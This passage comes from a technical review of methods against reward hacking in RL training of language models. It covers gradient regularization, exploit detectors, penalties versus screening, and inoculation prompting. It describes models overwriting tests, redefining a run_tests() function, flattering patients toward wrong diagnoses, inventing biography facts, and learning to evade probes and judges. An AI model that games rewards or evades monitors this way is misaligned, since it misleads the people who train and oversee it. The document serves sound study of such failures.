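The last row of the table shows Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, gradient regularization. It does not use a reference model. Training instead maximises

E[r] − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the regularization. The second term steers the policy away from places where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. The idea is that exploits often occupy such places. For example, a judge may give a high score to a wrong answer with one peculiar arrangement of brackets and a low score to nearly the same answer without it. In the runs with the judge, the gradient became larger as the hacking began.

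Computing the exact gradient of the second term would be expensive, so the method approximates it. It computes the ordinary loss gradient g₁, moves the weights a small distance ε along it, and computes a second gradient g₂ from the same rollouts. It then restores the original weights and updates them with

g₁ + γ (g₂ − g₁)/ε

In one set of mathematics runs, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a negligible increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the rollouts.

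Gradient regularization had the highest accuracy in all four settings. Its advantage with the rule-based reward seems to come partly from focusing less on the format terms, which could contribute up to 3 to the reward, compared with 2 for a correct answer. The unregularized policy concentrated on these terms, while the regularized one followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. The comparison with the KL penalty is not entirely even, because Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and report only one for the KL runs in mathematics.

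They also tested reference resets, which they interpret as an indirect form of the same regularization. On a summarisation task with a learned reward model, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Neither starting with a lower β nor lowering it gradually matched this, even though the formula predicts the same optimum, so the benefit seems to come from how training proceeds. However, resets made no real difference to one of the four models, and on a chat task they did worse than an ordinary KL penalty at two of three model sizes.

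Gradient regularization can't detect an exploit that the verifier reliably accepts. Moya and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the verifier accepts everything and both the gradient and the correction are zero, however many outputs are wrong. The "Certainly" plateau was close to this, because nearly every output eventually earned the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such a flat but wrong solution, though they did not see this happen. An agent that overwrites a test file may create the same problem, since the exploit works every time, even with small changes in wording.

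## Detecting exploits during training and withholding reward

The safeguards described so far mostly try to block exploits before the policy can earn reward from them. Some recent recipes also run a detector during training. It checks rollouts, including those that passed every test, and changes how the ones it flags affect the update. The detector may be a list of suspicious commands, a language model judge, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). It looks for signs of cheating, unlike the judges that compare an answer with a reference.

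A recipe can give a flagged rollout zero reward, subtract a penalty from its reward, or exclude it from the update, which researchers call screening.

### What a flag does to the advantages

Suppose a group of eight rollouts attempts a coding problem. Two solve it honestly, two pass by overwriting the tests, and four fail. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, and the detector flags both exploits. GRPO then gives these advantages:

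| Treatment of flagged rollouts | Honest solutions (2) | Exploits (2) | Failed attempts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Exclusion | +1.41 | No update | −0.71 |

Giving zero reward to responses with detected exploits scores them the same as failed attempts, and a negative reward scores them lower. Excluding those responses from the update prevents it from reinforcing the exploits but does not train the policy to avoid them.

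The choice between zero reward, exclusion and a negative reward matters most on hard problems. If one rollout contains an exploit and the other seven fail, zero reward and exclusion both leave the group with no learning signal. A reward of −1 gives the exploit an advantage of −2.65 and each failed attempt +0.38, which discourages the exploit but makes the seven wrong answers slightly more likely.

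Negative rewards also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose two rollouts are honest solutions, six fail, and the detector wrongly flags one of the solutions. Excluding that solution only wastes it. With zero reward, it gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the failures. With a reward of −1, its advantage is −2.00 while the failures get 0, so the update discourages a correct program more than a wrong one.

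### A loophole that Qwen3-4B learned to use

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested these choices on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the submitted code defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests. The prompt does not suggest doing this, and a correct solution receives the same reward as an exploit. A separate check against the real tests provides the ground truth.

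A first round of experiments used three seeds per setting. Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. Without a safeguard, the model learned the exploit in every run, in about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of answers on the evaluation problems were exploits, and another 14% were correct solutions that also replaced the tests.

With exact labels in place of a detector, penalties and screening both nearly eliminated the exploit, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Realistic detectors gave less consistent results:

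| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | About 0% exploits | 0.9% exploits |
| Probe | No run learned the exploit | 1 of 3 runs learned it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Some protection, but weaker coding | 2 of 3 runs learned it, with weaker coding |

The probe classified only about 80% of rollouts correctly during the penalty runs, but it worked better than exact labels with 10% flipped at random. With those noisy labels, the model learned the exploit in one of three penalty runs, and the average exploit rate was 15%. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, so most of its errors were false alarms. At the same detector accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did.

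Most runs either avoided the exploit or ended up using it in 40% to 60% of answers. With three seeds, one unlucky run can therefore decide which method looks better. In the runs that learned the exploit, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, and some of these policies appeared to have learned to exploit flaws in the detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* covers this environment and a medical one. It reports that the best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole, but stresses that detection was imperfect and results varied between runs.

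### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, which needs no detector, developers use the training prompt to tell the model to use the loophole or that doing so is acceptable, and they remove this instruction after training. They hope the model learns to cheat only when asked.

In the first LeetCode experiments, this gave only partial protection. Some runs rarely cheated once the instruction was removed, while others cheated almost as much as unprotected models. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

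Khalifa and colleagues compared inoculation prompts with penalties for cheating in their number-puzzle testbed, where the model can edit the test. Both kept the cheating rate below 20%. The prompts worked faster, but the penalties preserved more of the model's ability to solve the puzzles without cheating. Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. The penalties depended on knowing which rollouts had cheated, information a project would not usually have.

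### Detectors that had not seen the exploit

The November 2026 study used ten seeds per setting, and most of its detectors had no examples of the exploit. Wong and colleagues trained the standard probe on examples of deception and flattery in other tasks. They gave the standard judge, Qwen3 235B, a general description of cheating that did not mention the loophole. They set both detectors to flag about 5% of honest responses in validation data.

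Most runs still learned the exploit when either the judge or the probe set a penalty. The models trained with the judge solved 12.7% of test problems, only slightly more than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. The earlier probe probably did better because its training data included this exploit. Wong and colleagues also trained a new probe on outputs from three unprotected runs, and it prevented the exploit when they repeated those runs. It also suppressed exploits in seven runs with new seeds, but it became less reliable as those runs went on.

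A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. This fits the arithmetic experiments described earlier, in which policies learned to exploit systematic verifier errors but not random ones. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to remain more effective during it. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the final models solved 19.4% of problems. Letting a judge reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy late in training but reduced GLM's.

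### How large the penalty has to be

In the LeetCode environment, a correct solution earned a reward of 3, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The standard penalty for a flagged exploit was also 3, which left it with 0.5, the same as a wrong program that compiled. The penalty was therefore closer to withholding the reward than to giving a negative one.

Suppose the detector flags a share t of exploits and a share f of honest attempts, the penalty is P, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. An exploit then earns 3.5 − tP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fP. Cheating pays less than trying honestly only if

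(t − f)P > 3(1 − s)

A 90% accurate detector with random errors flags 90% of exploits (t = 0.9) and 10% of honest attempts (f = 0.1). With a penalty of 3, an exploit earns an average reward of 0.8. Wong and colleagues compare this with about 1.25 for an honest attempt at the 35% success rate typical when the exploit starts to spread. The exploit would still earn more than an honest attempt on problems the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

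The standard probe caught 51% of exploits on a test set and flagged 9.6% of other responses. At those rates, cheating yields a higher expected reward unless the policy solves at least about 59% of problems. The reward therefore favored cheating even if the policy never learned to evade the probe.

A larger penalty or a more sensitive detector can reverse this. Interventions that changed the reward more prevented more exploits, while small or infrequent penalties failed to stop them. But when the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the correctness reward, the policy stopped solving problems in 40% of runs. Stronger probe-based penalties also made the policy more likely to evade detection.

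Easier problems help by raising s. On a training set where the model initially solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, the share of unprotected runs that learned the exploit fell from 100% to 60%. The exploit also took hold about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so a lack of training time does not explain the lower share.

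The order of the problems may matter too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use a few smaller training runs to simulate when detectable exploits will become dominant under a new recipe. By choosing among orderings of the same tasks, they found some that allowed training to run 96.6% longer without exploits. They also found that the starting exploit rate did not determine when exploits took over, and that the timing varied between repeated runs.

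### Why perfect screening failed

Screening with exact labels failed in four of ten seeds in the later LeetCode experiments, although it removed every labeled exploit from the update. It failed because the labels counted a rollout as an exploit only if it successfully replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. A rollout that replaced the tests but had a correct solution stayed in the update and earned the full reward. Training could therefore reinforce test replacement, which then spread to problems the policy could not solve.

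A detector should flag attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 173,561 labelled coding trajectories from Qwen3-8B. They trained some detectors to recognise any attempt and others only successful exploits. For trajectories on the same problem, they measured how often each detector scored one with an attempted shortcut higher than one without. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on attempts did this 96% to 99.8% of the time. Those trained only on successes did so only 13% to 65% of the time, because their training data labelled failed attempts as harmless.

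The main detector uses activations that the policy already computes while writing code, so it needs no extra pass through a language model. When the detector was used to set strong penalties in GRPO, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the policy kept producing honest, correct solutions. This is good evidence that the penalties reduced the exploit. However, the detector was trained on thousands of shortcuts by the same model in the same kind of task, and a project facing a new exploit would not have such examples.

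### Flattery and invented facts

The November study also tested two exploits that are harder to identify from a single action. In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. Agreeing with the reference physician earns a reward of 1, but agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5. In the biography environment, the reward gives too much weight to the number of facts, so the model learns to invent them.

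Wong and colleagues made the detectors more sensitive and replaced some hard training examples with easier ones. They also used more capable judges and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table shows changes in the exploit rate relative to training without a detector.

| Environment and detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
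| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved medical detectors reduced exploits to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance was 1.2 points lower with the probe than without a detector, and unchanged with the judge. The biography judge also removed most of the exploit, but the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in the biographies written by the model trained with it, compared with 11% without a detector and 49% after training with the original, balanced reward.

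The improved medical probe caught 75% of exploits instead of 18%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 48%. Screening seems to have made this tolerable, because it discards wrongly flagged honest answers without penalizing them. Wong and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using labelled examples from the same environments, so a team that doesn't know which exploit to expect might get worse results.

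### False alarms when exploits are rare

Many false alarms may be acceptable when the agent cheats in a large share of rollouts, but they are a bigger problem when cheating is rare. Kim and colleagues analysed FrogNano's trajectories with simple rules, and most of the trajectories these rules flagged were false alarms. Withholding reward from every flagged trajectory would have denied it to about 21% of the honest ones. Debugging with Git and adding regression tests were common causes of false alarms, and penalizing these practices could teach an agent to check its work less.

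Even a more accurate detector can produce mostly false flags when exploits are rare. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a small model that caught 83% of exploits in a set of recorded agent trajectories while flagging 5% of honest ones. A language model judge caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate and cost roughly 10,000 times as much per trajectory. If 120 of 10,000 rollouts contained exploits, the small model would catch about 100 of them and wrongly flag about 494 others, so five out of six flags would be false. It would work better as a first filter, with a more careful review before any rollout loses its reward.

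That review may need more than the agent's transcript. Zheng, Di and colleagues gave a language model 40 trajectories with their task descriptions and outcomes, but no record of what had happened on the host machine or what had determined the reward. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as exploits. The sample is small, but it shows how hard it can be to tell from a transcript whether an action affected the reward. The grader's code and a record of how it produced the score can help the reviewer decide.

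### When fewer flags do not mean fewer exploits

If flags become less common during a run, the policy may be cheating less, or the detector may be missing more. In one LeetCode run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never used the exploit, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at first and almost none by step 400. By then, it caught only 48% of a separate set of known exploits, down from 89%. If the policy had started cheating later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the cases.

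A project can check whether its detector still catches exploits by regularly testing it on a fixed set of known ones. If the detector is a probe, the test has to use activations from the current policy, because activations change during training. A second detector is a weaker check because it can share the first one's weaknesses. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Hidden tests or human audits of a random sample are less likely to share a judge's weaknesses. The sample should include rollouts that the detector did not flag. Deng and colleagues warn that intervening during training gives models an incentive to hide exploits.

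### What production reports leave out

Wong and colleagues could count exploits exactly and repeat each experiment ten times, but they used one small model and loopholes they had chosen in advance. Production runs involve larger models and a wider range of exploits, but reports on them rarely include a comparison run without the detector. Reflection reports no such run for Beam's judge, and Xiaomi's comparison cannot isolate the effect of cancelling rewards for cheating.

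*The Verification Horizon* is the main exception, because it compares training with and without a trajectory monitor. The Qwen team applied the penalty to tokens rather than only to the whole rollout. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so penalizing tokens could reduce the harm to honest work in the same trajectory, but the team did not compare this with a penalty on the whole rollout.

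Production teams could count exploits independently of the detector by adding a few tasks with a known loophole, where a program can determine exactly whether the policy used it. They would need to exclude these tasks from the training updates so that the policy could not learn from them. If the detector raised flags less often while the policy exploited these tasks at least as often as before, the team would know that the detector was missing more exploits.
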